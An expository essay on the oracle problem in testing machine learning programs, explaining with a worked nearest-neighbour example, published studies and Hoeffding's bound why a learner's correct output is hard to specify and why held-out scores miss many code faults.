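# The oracle problem for machine learning programs: why a learner's correct output cannot be specified directly

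## Learning programs, software tests and held-out data

A machine learning program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Learning programs flag fraudulent payments, trade stocks and help identify heart failure. Like all software, they contain programming errors, which engineers look for by running the program and comparing its output with the correct output. The oracle problem is the lack of a good way to make that comparison, and learning programs are a notorious case of it.

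### Six plants and a learner

Supervised learning is the kind of machine learning in which every example comes with its answer. Suppose a botanist has measured the leaves of six plants and has determined, by a slower but more reliable method, which of two species each plant belongs to. The leaves are 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 centimetres long. The three short-leaved plants are species A and the three long-leaved plants are species B. The botanist wants to identify the species of new plants from leaf length alone. The leaf lengths and species of the six plants are the training data. Leaf length is the only feature, meaning a measurable property, and the species is the label, meaning the answer.

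A learner is a program that runs a training algorithm on training data and returns a model, which is a function that maps new inputs to predictions. Here, it maps a length to a species. The true relation between length and species is the target function, and the botanist knows it at only six points. In the notation of *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, the target function is *c*, the labels are *c*(*x*₁), …, *c*(*x*ₘ), and the learner has to find a model *h* that resembles *c* with a very small generalisation error. This error is the expected rate at which *h* is wrong over all valid inputs, including those nobody has collected.

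The learner in this example is a 3-nearest-neighbour classifier. For a new plant, it finds the three training plants with the closest leaf lengths and returns the label that most of them have. If the new plant's leaves are 4.8 centimetres long, its distances from the six rows, in order, are 3.8, 2.8, 1.8, 1.2, 2.2 and 3.2. The nearest three are the plants with leaves of 6, 3 and 7 centimetres. Their labels are B, A and B, so the classifier predicts B.

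A loss is a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from the labels. The simplest loss counts 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. By this measure, the botanist's model has a loss of zero on its own six rows. A nearest-neighbour learner just stores the rows, without using a loss, but training a neural network depends on one. The *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), describes the usual routine. Training starts with small random values for the network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. The program compares each output with the known answer and uses the loss to adjust the weights, repeating this over the data until the output is good enough.

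Because the starting values are random, two training runs on the same data can produce different models. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so a different seed gives a different run. The 3-nearest-neighbour classifier makes no random choices, which is one reason it is a convenient example.

### The algorithm, the program and the model

When somebody complains that "the classifier is wrong", the complaint could be about any of three objects.

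*Multiple-Implementation Testing of Supervised Learning Software*, by Alebiosu, Srisakaokul and colleagues, gives the nearest-neighbour algorithm as six lines of pseudocode. The algorithm takes the labelled rows and a new entry, computes the distance from the entry to every row, sorts the distances from lowest to highest, keeps the K nearest rows, and gives the entry the most frequent label among them. The pseudocode does not set K or define "distance", so every programmer has to choose a definition of distance.

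The program is the code that implements the algorithm, often using a framework such as scikit-learn or PyTorch. The model is what the program returns when it runs on particular data. For the six plants, the model is a simple rule that assigns A to leaves shorter than 4.5 centimetres and B to longer ones.

A good algorithm, correctly coded, will still return a bad model if the training data are bad. Murphy, Kaiser and Arias point out in *An Approach to Software Testing of Machine Learning Applications* that a formal proof of an algorithm's quality doesn't guarantee that the code implements it correctly. One of their examples is SVM-Light, an implementation of support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. In theory, the method solves one optimisation problem over the whole training set. Because this is inefficient, SVM-Light solves the problem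 on subsets, merges the results and stops at a threshold of improvement, so it may not reach the mathematical optimum. Murphy and colleagues count this as a deviation from the specification, even though the programmers had a good reason for it.

Ordinary mistakes are also common. Alebiosu and colleagues cite a study by Thung, Wang, Lo and Jiang in which 22.6% of the bugs examined in machine learning systems came from implementations that did not follow the expected behaviour.

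Keeping the three objects apart matters when something needs repair. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) describes fixing a model's errors by retraining it on additional data, often the inputs that the testers generated, without changing the source code. This is sensible for a model, but it does not fix a fault in the learner, because retraining runs the same faulty code. One also cannot tell from a bad model which kind of repair it needs. Zhang and colleagues write that bugs can be in the data, the learning program or the framework, and that low accuracy is typically a joint effect of all of them.

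### Two meanings of "testing"

*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) gives the textbook account of a software test. A test case contains an input and the output that the program must produce for it. The tester runs the program on the input and compares the actual output with the required one. The test passes if they are the same and fails otherwise. For example, a test of the botanist's program could train it on the six rows, ask it about 4.8 and check that it answers B.

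To a machine learning researcher, testing means measuring a model on labelled data that the learner never saw. The standard practice, as ISTQB sets it out, is to divide the available data into a training set, a validation set for tuning the model, and a test or "holdout" set for the final measurement. The result is a held-out score. Suppose the botanist had kept back four more plants:

| Leaf length (cm) | True species | Model's prediction |
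|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | A | A |
| 4.8 | A | B |
| 5.2 | B | B |
| 7.1 | B | B |

The model classifies three of the four plants correctly, for a held-out score of 75%. For row 4.8, it predicts B. The researcher marks this as an error because the plant is species A, but the engineer's test passes because the three nearest neighbours give B. B is the algorithm-expected output, the answer that a faultless implementation of the algorithm would return. It can differ from the true label even when the code is correct.

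A software engineer who finds a wrong answer reports it as a bug, while a machine learning researcher adds it to a count of errors. In one of ISTQB's worked examples, a model must reach 98% accuracy on 601 cases, so it must get at least 589 right and can make at most twelve mistakes.

*AI Assurance* (2026) calls the confusion of testing with evaluation "one of the most consequential terminology errors in AI engineering". It reasonably distinguishes a test, which gives pass or fail on a single case, from an evaluation, which gives a score over a dataset. It assigns infrastructure, data schemas and interface contracts to tests, and the quality and safety of the model's output to evaluations, but it doesn't assign the program that trains the model to either.

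Murphy and colleagues found that "testing", "regression", "validation" and "model" also meant different things to the two groups they were writing for. "Validation" may be the most confusing. In ISTQB's foundation syllabus, *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), it means checking that software meets its users' needs, but in the board's AI syllabus a validation dataset is data for tuning a model. Murphy and colleagues use the word for measuring accuracy on the training data with the labels removed.

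### Specification, oracle and fault

The expected output in an engineer's test usually comes from a specification, a statement of what the program should do. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use the example of a program that squares its input. If *i* is the input and *o* the output, the specification is *o* = *i*², which gives the correct output for every input.

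An oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output for a given input is correct. A pocket calculator can serve as the oracle for the squaring program, and so can a person who can tell whether the output is right. Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true or false. The function is partial, so an oracle may give no verdict on some records. They also define a "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer, but concede that nobody can have one outside the most trivial cases.

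A fault is a mistake in the code. In the ISTQB syllabus, a person's error leaves a fault in the code (the syllabus's preferred term is "defect"), and the fault may then cause a failure, in which the program does something it should not or omits something it should do. Some faults cause a failure every time the faulty code runs, others do so only in particular circumstances, and some never do. Testing can therefore show that faults are present but cannot prove that they are absent, an old principle that ISTQB repeats. A silent fault causes no crash or error message and leaves the output looking plausible.

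### A faulty version of the classifier

The algorithm on paper can serve as the specification for the botanist's classifier once someone fills in its gaps. Let K be 3, let the distance be the difference in leaf length, and let the earlier row win when two rows are equally far away. Ties are easy to forget. Murphy and colleagues tested a program for MartiRank, a ranking algorithm that sorts repeatedly, and noticed that the algorithm did not specify whether rows with equal values should keep their original order. The program's sorting routine did not preserve that order. The developers agreed that it should, and the team replaced the routine.

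Suppose the programmer makes a small mistake. Python numbers the six rows from 0 to 5. The programmer remembers that the last row is number 5 and writes a loop over `range(5)`, which stops at 4. The program runs without crashing but never reads the last row, which holds the plant with 8-centimetre leaves.

For the query 4.8 the slip makes no difference. The plant at 8 was only the fifth nearest, so the neighbours are still 6, 3 and 7 and the answer is still B. One query proves little, of course. But with a single feature and six rows it is possible to go through all of them:

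| Query | Neighbours, correct version | Neighbours, faulty version | Answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 3.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | A |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | A |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | 3, 6, 7 | 3, 6, 7 | B |
| above 5.5 | 6, 7, 8 | 3, 6, 7 | B |

The boundaries are the midpoints where one row replaces another as the third-nearest neighbour. For instance, the plants at 2 and 7 are equally far from 4.5, and above 4.5 the plant at 7 is closer.

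The correct and faulty programs differ only in the last row of the table, where the correct one uses the plant at 8 and the faulty one has to use the plant at 3 instead, which is labelled A. Both still predict B, because the plants at 6 and 7 are labelled B and form a majority of the three.

Only the boundaries remain to be checked. At 3.5, the plants at 1 and 6 tie for third nearest, but the plants at 2 and 3 are already among the neighbours, so the answer is A either way. At 5.5, the plants at 3 and 8 tie in the correct version, and the answer is B either way. The tie decides the label only at 4.5. Both versions contain the tied plants, at 2 and 7, and choose the one in the earlier row, so both return A. The two programs therefore agree on every possible leaf length.

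A tester who keeps these six rows and tries more and more plants will therefore never see a failure. ISTQB calls exhaustive testing infeasible except in trivial cases. This case is trivial, and the table covers every possible query, yet the faulty program still passes. A query is only part of the program's input, because the right answer for 4.8 depends on the plants in the training data as much as on 4.8 itself. Alebiosu and colleagues accordingly define a test input for a learner as a whole training set together with one unlabelled entry, and the expected output as the label that the algorithm should give that entry after training on that set. By this definition, the infinitely many queries in the table test the program on only one training set.

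## Why a learner has no known right answer to be tested against

To test the botanist's classifier on a second training set, a tester needs to know what it should predict after training on that set. The tester can work this out by hand in a few minutes if the set has six rows, but not if it is as large as the data sets people really train on. Long before learners were common, software engineers had a name for programs whose correct output a tester cannot work out in practice.

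### From Howden to Weyuker

According to Barr and colleagues, the term "test oracle" first appeared in William Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing*, published in July 1978. The paper describes situations in which testing can formally prove a program correct, and gives statistics on how often different testing strategies reveal the errors in a collection of programs. Both depend on someone being able to tell correct output from incorrect output. Howden made this explicit in a 1981 survey, where he wrote that testing requires an oracle, an external mechanism for checking the output. The oracle can be a table, hand-calculated values, simulation results or an informal design description. The software tester Michael Bolton quotes the passage on the blog DevelopSense, mainly to disagree with it.

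In *Pseudo-Oracles for Non-Testable Programs* (1981), Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker discuss programs whose correct output is not known in advance. They write that a programmer usually runs some test cases and considers the program correct once those cases run correctly. But people write some programs "in order to determine the answer in the first place", and would not bother if they already had it. For these programs, Davis and Weyuker proposed a pseudo-oracle, a separately written program for the same specification. The tester gives both programs the same input and compares the outputs.

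Weyuker returned to the subject alone in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). Weyuker defines a program as non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if determining the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Testers can still run such a program on as many test cases as they like, but the difficulty is in judging the results.

Weyuker describes three classes of such programs:

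- programs that people write to find an answer nobody has yet
- programs that produce so much output that nobody can check all of it
- programs whose tester has misunderstood the specification, and so compares the output with the wrong one

A learner can belong to all three classes at once. People run it to find an unknown function. If it trains a neural network, its output may be millions of weights, which nobody will read. Testers also misunderstand what it should return, for instance if they take the true species of the botanist's 4.8-centimetre plant as the expected output.

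The formal theory of testing took longer to include the oracle. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl revisited that theory in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* in 2011, almost thirty years after Weyuker's paper.

### Recognising a wrong answer without the right one

Testers can often reject a result "without actually knowing the correct answer", as Weyuker put it. If a program adds up the assets of a large company and prints $300, an accountant can tell that the total is wrong without adding anything up. The accountant has a partial oracle, a means of recognising some wrong outputs. The accountant could not use it to recognise a total in the millions that was wrong by a few hundred dollars.

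Weyuker's other example is the sine of 42°. Many people remember that sin 30° is 0.5 and that sin 45° is about 0.7071. The sine rises between these angles, so sin 42° must lie between the two values. The sine curve also bends downwards here, so it lies above the straight line joining the two known points, which gives a tighter lower bound. The angle 42° is four fifths of the way from 30° to 45°, so the line's height there is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2071, or about 0.6657. Any program that returns a value outside the range from 0.6657 to 0.7071 is wrong. The true value is about 0.6691, so a program that returned 0.68 would pass this check despite being wrong.

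Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only right behaviour, and complete if it accepts all right behaviour. The bounds on sin 42° are complete but not sound. They never reject a correct program, so a rejection is strong evidence of a fault, but a pass proves little because a faulty program can also pass. Most oracles proposed for learners are, at best, complete but not sound.

### Where a verdict can come from

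Barr and colleagues surveyed 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle's verdict comes from. The largest group (317 publications) deals with specified oracles, which judge a program against a formal specification. One early system tested code for stacks (lists where items are added and removed at the same end) against an equation: adding an item and then removing it must give back the original stack, unless the stack was full. Many programs have no formal specification, and when one exists, it may be too abstract to compare easily with the program's output.

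Derived oracles (245 publications) take the verdict from another available source, such as the documentation, an earlier version of the program, a second implementation, or a known relation between two runs. Testers often fall back on these because specifications go out of date. An earlier version is a convenient oracle, but tests that take current behaviour as correct can detect only later changes, not faults that are already there (*Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, 2026).

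A tester can use implicit oracles (76 publications) without knowing what the program is for, because a crash is nearly always a failure. These oracles take little effort to apply, even to millions of random inputs, but they can miss silent faults. For example, the botanist's program would pass because it skips the last row and keeps running.

The remaining 56 publications cover the case where no automated oracle is available and a person has to judge the output. Researchers try to reduce the work with fewer, shorter test cases, or to make it easier by using realistic inputs instead of random ones. Neither approach helps much with a learner, because a person can judge a single prediction, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, but doesn't know what the weights of a neural network should be.

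Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, note that researchers use "non-testable system" and "oracle problem" interchangeably. They give machine learning as an example of software whose outcome is unpredictable because its purpose is to discover new knowledge. They left specification-based testing out of their study because they took the oracle problem to imply that there is no specification. However, a learner can have a complete specification and still have an oracle problem. The nearest-neighbour algorithm is a complete specification once the details it leaves open are settled, but it gives the tester no expected output until somebody carries it out, and on a large data set that takes a computer running another program.

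The other program, used as the oracle, can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) argues that the failure to examine oracles is a bigger problem than their absence. Every test run uses the oracle but no test checks it, so its faults go unnoticed.

### Two ranking programs

Murphy and colleagues applied these ideas to learners in 2007, when they found very little published work on testing machine learning software. A company had commissioned an application to predict which of its devices would fail. Every device fails eventually, so the application ranked the devices by how prone they were to failure instead of sorting them into "will fail" and "will not fail". The data had hundreds of attributes and tens of thousands of rows, and nobody knew the correct ranking.

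One of the algorithms was MartiRank, which trains in rounds. In round *N* it divides the training data into *N* sub-lists, each with an equal share of the failures. It tries sorting each sub-list by every attribute, in ascending and descending order, and keeps the sort that best moves the failures to the top. The model is the list of divisions and sorts, which the program repeats on new devices. The other was the support vector machine, in the SVM-Light implementation.

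The team looked for test cases in three places. They studied the problem and its real data, which had many missing and repeated values. They checked the algorithm's definition for anything its designers had left vague. They also looked through the program's runtime options for clues to how it handled data. One option of the MartiRank program, for example, turned off a random shuffle of the rows. If no attribute has repeated values, every sort has only one possible result, so the original order of the rows should not matter. The team shuffled such data and checked that the final ranking stayed the same.

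Reading the algorithm also let them build what they called predictable data sets, which a correct implementation should rank perfectly. In one, each row was labeled 1 if its first attribute was below a certain number and 0 otherwise, and two more columns contained random noise. They describe this as the only part of their work where they could say there was a correct output.

The team found MartiRank's problem with tied rows by building data that would be ranked perfectly if tied rows kept their order, but might not be otherwise. The ranking came out imperfect, and printing the order of the rows after each round helped them find the cause. They could tell what one round of sorting should do, even though they could not have said what the final ranking of real devices should be.

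Other kinds of oracle revealed other faults. The program crashed when the data had more attributes than expected. When the data contained negative labels, which the algorithm did not cover, it gave obviously incorrect rankings without an error or warning. After a developer reorganised some code, the models differed from the previous version's, and the team traced the difference to a global variable that the new code was overwriting.

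MartiRank also happened to exist in two versions, an original in Perl and a faster one in C, so each could serve as a pseudo-oracle for the other. They disagreed on data with missing values because of a fault in the original. Its sorting code assumed that comparisons are transitive, meaning that if *a* ties with *b* and *b* ties with *c*, then *a* ties with *c*. Missing values can break that rule. If a comparison with a missing value counts as a tie, then 7 ties with the missing value and the missing value ties with 2, but 7 and 2 don't tie. A sort that relies on the rule can then leave 7 and 2 in the wrong order, which is roughly how missing values disturbed the order of the known ones in MartiRank.

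SVM-Light produced different models when the team shuffled the training rows, even though no two rows had a value or a label in common. The models were not equivalent, because they ranked the same new data differently. This happened with the linear and polynomial kernels, which determine the shape of the boundary between the classes, but never with the radial basis kernel. Mathematically, a support vector machine should produce the same model for any row order. The models differed because SVM-Light takes the shortcut of solving the problem on subsets and stopping early.

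These results show that testing can find real faults in learners, but not how many faults it misses. The team did not plant faults to measure this, and left that check for later work.

### Why the right answer is missing

Zhang and colleagues call machine learning "a particularly pernicious instance" of the oracle problem. Several difficulties combine to make it so.

The target function is unknown. A botanist who knew how species depends on leaf length would write the rule down and not need a learner.

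The labels cannot serve as the known right answer, because they are only noisy samples of the target function. The slower method of identifying species may sometimes give the wrong answer. The two species may also overlap in leaf length. Suppose that 80% of all plants with 5-centimetre leaves are species B and 20% are species A. The best prediction for a 5-centimetre leaf is B, and it is wrong for one such plant in five. In general, if a proportion *p* of the plants with a given leaf length are species B, no rule based on length alone can have an expected error rate on those plants below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*.

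A correct learner should therefore get some labels wrong. Suppose the botanist's data included a seventh plant, with leaves of 2.5 centimetres and the label B. The plant may be unusual, or somebody may have mixed up two envelopes. For a new leaf of 2.5 centimetres, the 3-nearest-neighbour classifier uses the seventh plant and the plants at 2 and 3 centimetres, which have the labels B, A and A. It outputs A, which contradicts a label in its own training data. The algorithm is designed to let two ordinary neighbours outvote an odd one. If another programmer set K to 1 by mistake, that program would output B for this leaf and for every other leaf between 2.25 and 2.75 centimetres. A tester who used the label as the expected output would fail the correct program and pass the faulty one.

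Alebiosu and colleagues reject labels as an oracle because some inaccuracy is inherent in a learned model and is sometimes desirable. A model that fits its training data perfectly may have overfitted, which means it does badly on new data. They have no direct way to get the output the algorithm should produce, so they use a majority vote among several implementations as a stand-in.

Even the algorithm may not determine a single model. Any cut-off between 3 and 6 centimetres classifies all of the original six plants correctly. The perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms, adjusts its cut-off until it classifies every training row correctly, so the result depends on the starting point and the order of the rows. One run might stop at 3.7 and another at 4.5. The two resulting models would classify a plant with 4.2-centimetre leaves differently, though both runs were correct. The tester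 could check that a model separates the training data, but could not say in advance which model to expect.

Many learners also make random choices, but a learner can lack a known right answer without them. The 3-nearest-neighbour classifier makes no random choices, and its tester still has no expected output once the data set is too large to work through by hand. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) therefore overstate the role of randomness in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* when they argue that nobody can specify a system's output in advance, mainly because its reasoning is stochastic. Fixing the seed can make a run repeatable, but a faulty program will then repeat its faults. Randomness does make faults harder to notice, because two runs of a correct program can return different models. A difference between two models then no longer means that something is broken, and the tester has to know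 how much difference is normal.

Finally, a faulty learner can still reach the right answer, because training repeatedly corrects the model and can make up for some of the programmer's mistakes. Take a model with a single weight *w* and the loss (*w* − 3)², which is smallest when *w* is 3. The slope of the loss is 2(*w* − 3), and the learner repeatedly subtracts a tenth of the slope from *w*. Each step reduces the distance to 3 by 20%. If the programmer forgets the factor 2, each step reduces the distance by only 10%. Starting from zero, both versions print 3.000 after 100 steps, even though one uses the wrong formula for the slope.

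In *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?* (2019), Leotta, Olianas and colleagues imitated programmers' mistakes by automatically making small changes to the code of two learners from the scikit-learn library, a simple neural network and logistic regression. They then ran the altered programs on nine data sets. About two thirds of the changes had no effect on the results. The rest caused crashes and other errors, or changed the accuracy of the predictions.

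The two-thirds figure needs careful reading, because some changes have no effect on the data at hand. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0", for example, makes no difference if the number is always above 100, and a tester can hardly be blamed for missing that fault. I's more worrying that about 1% of the changes drastically damaged the predictions, but only in rare cases and on particular data sets, so a developer who used other data would see a learner that worked.

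### Three questions about one program

In the post on DevelopSense, Bolton objects to Howden's definition, arguing that an output is only ever correct relative to some model, theory or principle. For a learner, asking whether the output is correct can mean asking at least three things, namely whether the program follows the algorithm, whether the algorithm solves the problem its designers stated, and whether that was the right problem.

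Whether the row-order result for SVM-Light counts as a bug depends on the choice of specification. If the specification is the stated problem, which is to find the boundary with the widest margin over the whole training set, then a program that returns different models for different row orders is wrong for at least one of the orders. If the specification is the algorithm that the programmers chose, including its shortcut, the same behaviour may be correct. Murphy and colleagues took the stated problem as the specification, but an engineer who maintained SVM-Light could reasonably have taken the algorithm instead and closed the bug report.

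Nobody can tell from the code or the mathematics whether it was the right problem. The company's engineers needed to know which devices to worry about first, and even a perfect program for the yes-or-no question would have been no use to them. The negative labels are a similar case. The labels in the company's data were counts of past device failures, which are never negative, so the developers had not considered negative labels. That omission was a fault only for someone who wanted a general ranking program.

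Low accuracy doesn't show which of the three questions has the answer no. Leotta and colleagues list six causes of poor results besides faults in the code, including mislabelled data, an unsuitable objective and the wrong algorithm.

Weyuker's definition also applies differently to questions about the target function and questions about the algorithm. There is no oracle at all for the target function. For the algorithm, somebody could in principle obtain the expected output by carrying out every step correctly, and the obstacle is the amount of work. An easier way to determine what the algorithm should return would help testers check whether the program follows it, but would not reveal the target function.

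### Is "non-testable" too strong a word?

It is an odd word for programs in which people have found faults by testing. In the botanist's example, the program that skips the last row agreed with the correct one on every possible leaf length. But if one label is changed, so that the plant with 6-centimetre leaves is species A, the two programs disagree about a leaf of 8 centimetres. The correct program uses the plants at 8, 7 and 6, with the labels B, B and A, and answers B. The faulty one skips the plant at 8, so it uses those at 7, 6 and 3, with the labels B, A and A, and answers A. Anyone can work out the expected answer by hand, so this single query exposes the fault.

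Some more advanced systems can also be tested against known answers. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes tests of language models that explain decisions in small, fully described environments. A model checker, a program that analyses such an environment exhaustively, computes the exact value of every available action, and the testers compare the language model's answers with these values. The paper still calls the oracle problem a central challenge for machine learning components, but its tests avoid the problem by using questions that another program can answer exactly.

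Many wrong outputs are also easy to recognise. Bolton's example is a cosine of 4.2, which is impossible for any angle. A classifier that gives a probability of 1.3 is wrong, and so is a ranking that lists the same device twice.

Bolton goes further by denying that any oracle can prove a program correct. He would define an oracle as a means of recognising a problem, and by that definition learners have many. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on Cem Kaner's website, likewise calls it a myth that an oracle tells you whether a program passed the test. If no program has a perfect oracle, it is hard to see why learners should have a special name.

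The objection is right about the word, but a learner still differs greatly from a payroll program. The tester of a payroll program can pick any real employee and work out the correct pay, even if doing so is tedious. A learner's tester mostly has to make up data simple enough to have an obvious answer, and such data may not exercise the parts of the program that matter on real data. The changed label worked because the person who chose it already knew about the fault. Someone who didn't know could have tried many six-row data sets, including the botanist's own, without triggering the fault.

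An answer that looks obvious can also be uncertain. Murphy and colleagues built a data set in which each label was simply the first attribute plus one, again with two columns of noise. Two of SVM-Light's kernels ranked it perfectly, but the polynomial kernel did not. The team suspected the noise, removed it, and got a perfect ranking. The original test had probably failed because its supposedly known answer was wrong for that kernel. The team concluded that a data set that is predictable for one algorithm may not be for another, and considered this possibly their most important discovery.

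It is more accurate to call a learner non-testable on particular inputs than non-testable altogether. The program is as testable as any other on six well-chosen rows, but it was written to rank the company's tens of thousands of devices, and nobody could say what that ranking should have been.

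## The view that held-out scores are check enough

Nobody knew the correct ranking of the company's devices, but the company could still have measured how good a ranking was. It could have trained the program on older records, then counted how many of the devices that failed afterwards were near the top of the list. On one view, a learner needs no other check, because users want a model that predicts well, and anyone with labelled data can measure that without knowing the target function.

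### How far a score can be from the true rate

Suppose a model gets an unknown proportion *e* of all future cases wrong. A tester draws *n* labelled cases independently from the same population, keeps them out of training, and finds that the model gets a proportion *ê* of them wrong. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how far *ê* is likely to be from *e*.

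Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if the model gets case *i* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then *ê* is the average of the *X*ᵢ.

1. Choose any positive number *s*. The measured error exceeds *e* by *t* or more exactly when exp(*sn*(*ê* − *e*)) is at least exp(*snt*). A positive quantity whose average is *A* reaches *B* or more with a probability of at most *A*/*B*. The probability of such an excess is therefore at most the average of exp(*sn*(*ê* − *e*)), divided by exp(*snt*).
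2. The cases are independent, so this average is a product of *n* averages, one per case. Hoeffding proved that each of them is at most exp(*s*²/8) when the *X*ᵢ lie between 0 and 1. The probability is then at most exp(*ns*²/8 − *snt*).
3. This bound is smallest at *s* = 4*t*, where it equals exp(−2*nt*²). The same argument covers the case where *ê* is too low, so the probability of an error of *t* or more in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2*nt*²).

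A tester who accepts a probability δ of being misled sets 2 exp(−2*nt*²) equal to δ and solves for *t*:

*t* = √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. The margin then depends only on the number of test cases:

| Test cases | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 68 points |
| 100 | 13.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |

The botanist's 75% on four plants is therefore compatible with almost any true accuracy, but a score on 10,000 plants would be quite precise. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula's margin is conservative because it has to hold for every possible error rate. For a model that gets 589 of 601 cases right, the formula gives a margin of 5.5 points around 98%, whereas an exact binomial calculation puts the true accuracy between roughly 96.5% and 99%.

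The derivation assumes nothing about the learner, so the margin is the same whether the program is correct, faulty or a random number generator. This is an advantage over the other ways of checking a learner, which all require some knowledge of the algorithm. Held-out scores also fit what users care about. The programmer who forgot the factor 2 in the slope of the loss still got a weight of 3.000, and the mistake harmed nobody who uses that model.

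The derivation assumes that the tester fixed the model before looking at the test cases. If a team tries *k* models on the same cases and keeps the best, the margin has to hold for all of them at once, so ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2*k*/δ). With 100 models and 1,000 cases, the margin grows from 4.3 to 6.4 points. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook on building software around trained models, therefore recommends a separate test set that the team ideally uses only once, for the final model.

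The test cases must also come from the population on which people will use the model. Kästner gives the example of a cancer model developed on scans from one hospital. Another hospital may have different equipment and patients, and the margin from the first hospital's scans does not apply there.

### Judging a model by its fit to a purpose

Kästner also argues that a score is the right kind of evidence about a model, not just the best that testers can get. Kästner compares two functions. One returns the day after a given date. Its specification determines the answer for every date, so a single wrong answer is a bug, and no customer would accept a version that worked for 99% of dates. The other predicts from a medical image whether the patient has cancer. People train a model for this because they cannot write down the rules, and they accept that the model will make mistakes. A test suite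 that failed over a single misread image would reject every model anyone could build.

For this reason, Kästner advises against the term "model bug" and against calling models correct or incorrect. It is better to ask whether a model fits its purpose, meaning whether its predictions are good enough for a particular use despite its mistakes. Engineers, for example, rightly use Newton's laws at everyday speeds even though the laws are wrong near the speed of light.

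Kästner likens training to the early stage of a software project, when engineers interview users and write a specification. Both go from particular observations to a general rule, and both can arrive at an unsuitable one. One can then regard the trained model as a specification derived from data. Verifying a specification against itself makes little sense, so the remaining question is whether it suits the people who need it.

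The score a program needs depends on its use. Kästner notes that 99% accuracy could be terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions, while 10% could be useful in drug discovery, where researchers will look through many false leads. The score also has to be compared with a baseline. If one patient in 2,000 has cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right 99.95% of the time but never finds a case.

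This account is convincing for models, but it does not cover learners. Kästner sets aside coding mistakes in machine learning libraries because the libraries have specifications and their developers test them mostly like ordinary software. Anyone who thinks scores are check enough for a learner must also assume that a fault worth worrying about would lower the score. People often act as if this were true. Leotta and colleagues observe that practitioners rely on cross-validation, which trains and scores models on several different splits of the data, to verify their own code, although it was never meant for that.

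### What a score of 91% leaves open

Suppose a correct implementation of an algorithm would score 94% on a problem, but a programmer's faulty version scores 91%. The fault is serious, since it raises the share of wrong predictions by half, from 6% to 9%. But the programmer sees only the 91%, and a correct program would also score 91% on a harder problem where no model could do better.

More test data would not help the programmer. A million cases would shrink the margin around 91% to about 0.14 points, but the programmer would still need an independent estimate of the best attainable score to compare it with. If the programmer knew that 94% was attainable, about 2,050 cases would be enough to bring Hoeffding's margin below three points and expose the gap. Without such an estimate, the programmer may well blame the data for the 91% or be satisfied with it.

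A fault can also leave the score unchanged. The botanist's program that skips the last row scores 75% on the four held-out plants, just as the correct program does. Screening for a rare cancer is an extreme case, because a learner with a fault that made it return "no cancer" for everybody would still be 99.95% accurate. A tester who followed Kästner's advice would catch this fault by comparing the score with the baseline or by measuring recall, the share of actual cancer cases that the model finds, which would be zero. A fault that made the model miss a few of the cancers it would otherwise find would be much harder to notice from accuracy or recall.

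Someone who thinks held-out scores are enough can reply that these cases are invented, and that faults in real learners usually lower the score noticeably. Several teams have tested this claim by planting faults.

### How often a fault changes the score

The study by Leotta and colleagues, in which about two thirds of the planted faults had no effect, looks different once one separates out the faults that never ran. The team had 576 faulty versions of the neural network and 732 of logistic regression, each with one altered line, such as a minus in place of a plus, and ran them all on the nine data sets. In 39% of the neural network runs and 51% of the logistic regression runs, the program never reached the altered line, often because the line handled a kind of data or a setting that the experiment did not use. No test on those data could have revealed such a fault. The remaining runs divide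 as follows:

| Outcome when the altered line ran | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy as the correct program | 42% | 52% |
| Crash or other error | 44% | 38% |
| Different accuracy | 15% | 10% |

Programmers can notice a crash without a score, so the runs that matter here are those that reached the altered line and finished normally. Nearly four fifths of them had exactly the same accuracy as the correct program. Some of the changes were surely harmless, so this isn't the proportion of real damage that a score would miss, but it does mean that an unchanged score is weak evidence that the code hasn't changed.

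The accuracy changed in 799 runs and rose in 112 of them. A programmer who accepted every change that raised the score would have kept those faults. In about two fifths of the 799 runs, the program lost more than a third of its original accuracy. Such a drop is easy to see next to the correct program's result, but a programmer with a new learner and new data has no such result.

Thirteen faults met the team's definition of a dangerous silent bug, one that lowered the score by at least 20 points on one data set and by at most 5 points on each of the other eight. The team acknowledges that these cut-offs are arbitrary. One of the thirteen reversed a condition in logistic regression, so the program ran some lines meant for a different optimisation method. This fault did not lower the score on the five artificial data sets of two-coloured points. It lowered the score by less than 3 points on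 the three real data sets, and by 38 points on a data set that sorts people into eight body-mass classes by height and weight.

The library's developers had written unit tests, which are small checks of individual pieces of code, for both learners. These tests caught 1,029 of the 1,308 faults, or 79%, including eleven of the thirteen dangerous ones. Running a faulty version on one of the data sets produced an error or a changed accuracy only 29% of the time. Part of the gap is probably due to unit tests calling code that the data sets never reach. Still, the result supports Kästner's remark about libraries much better than it supports checking a learner by its scores.

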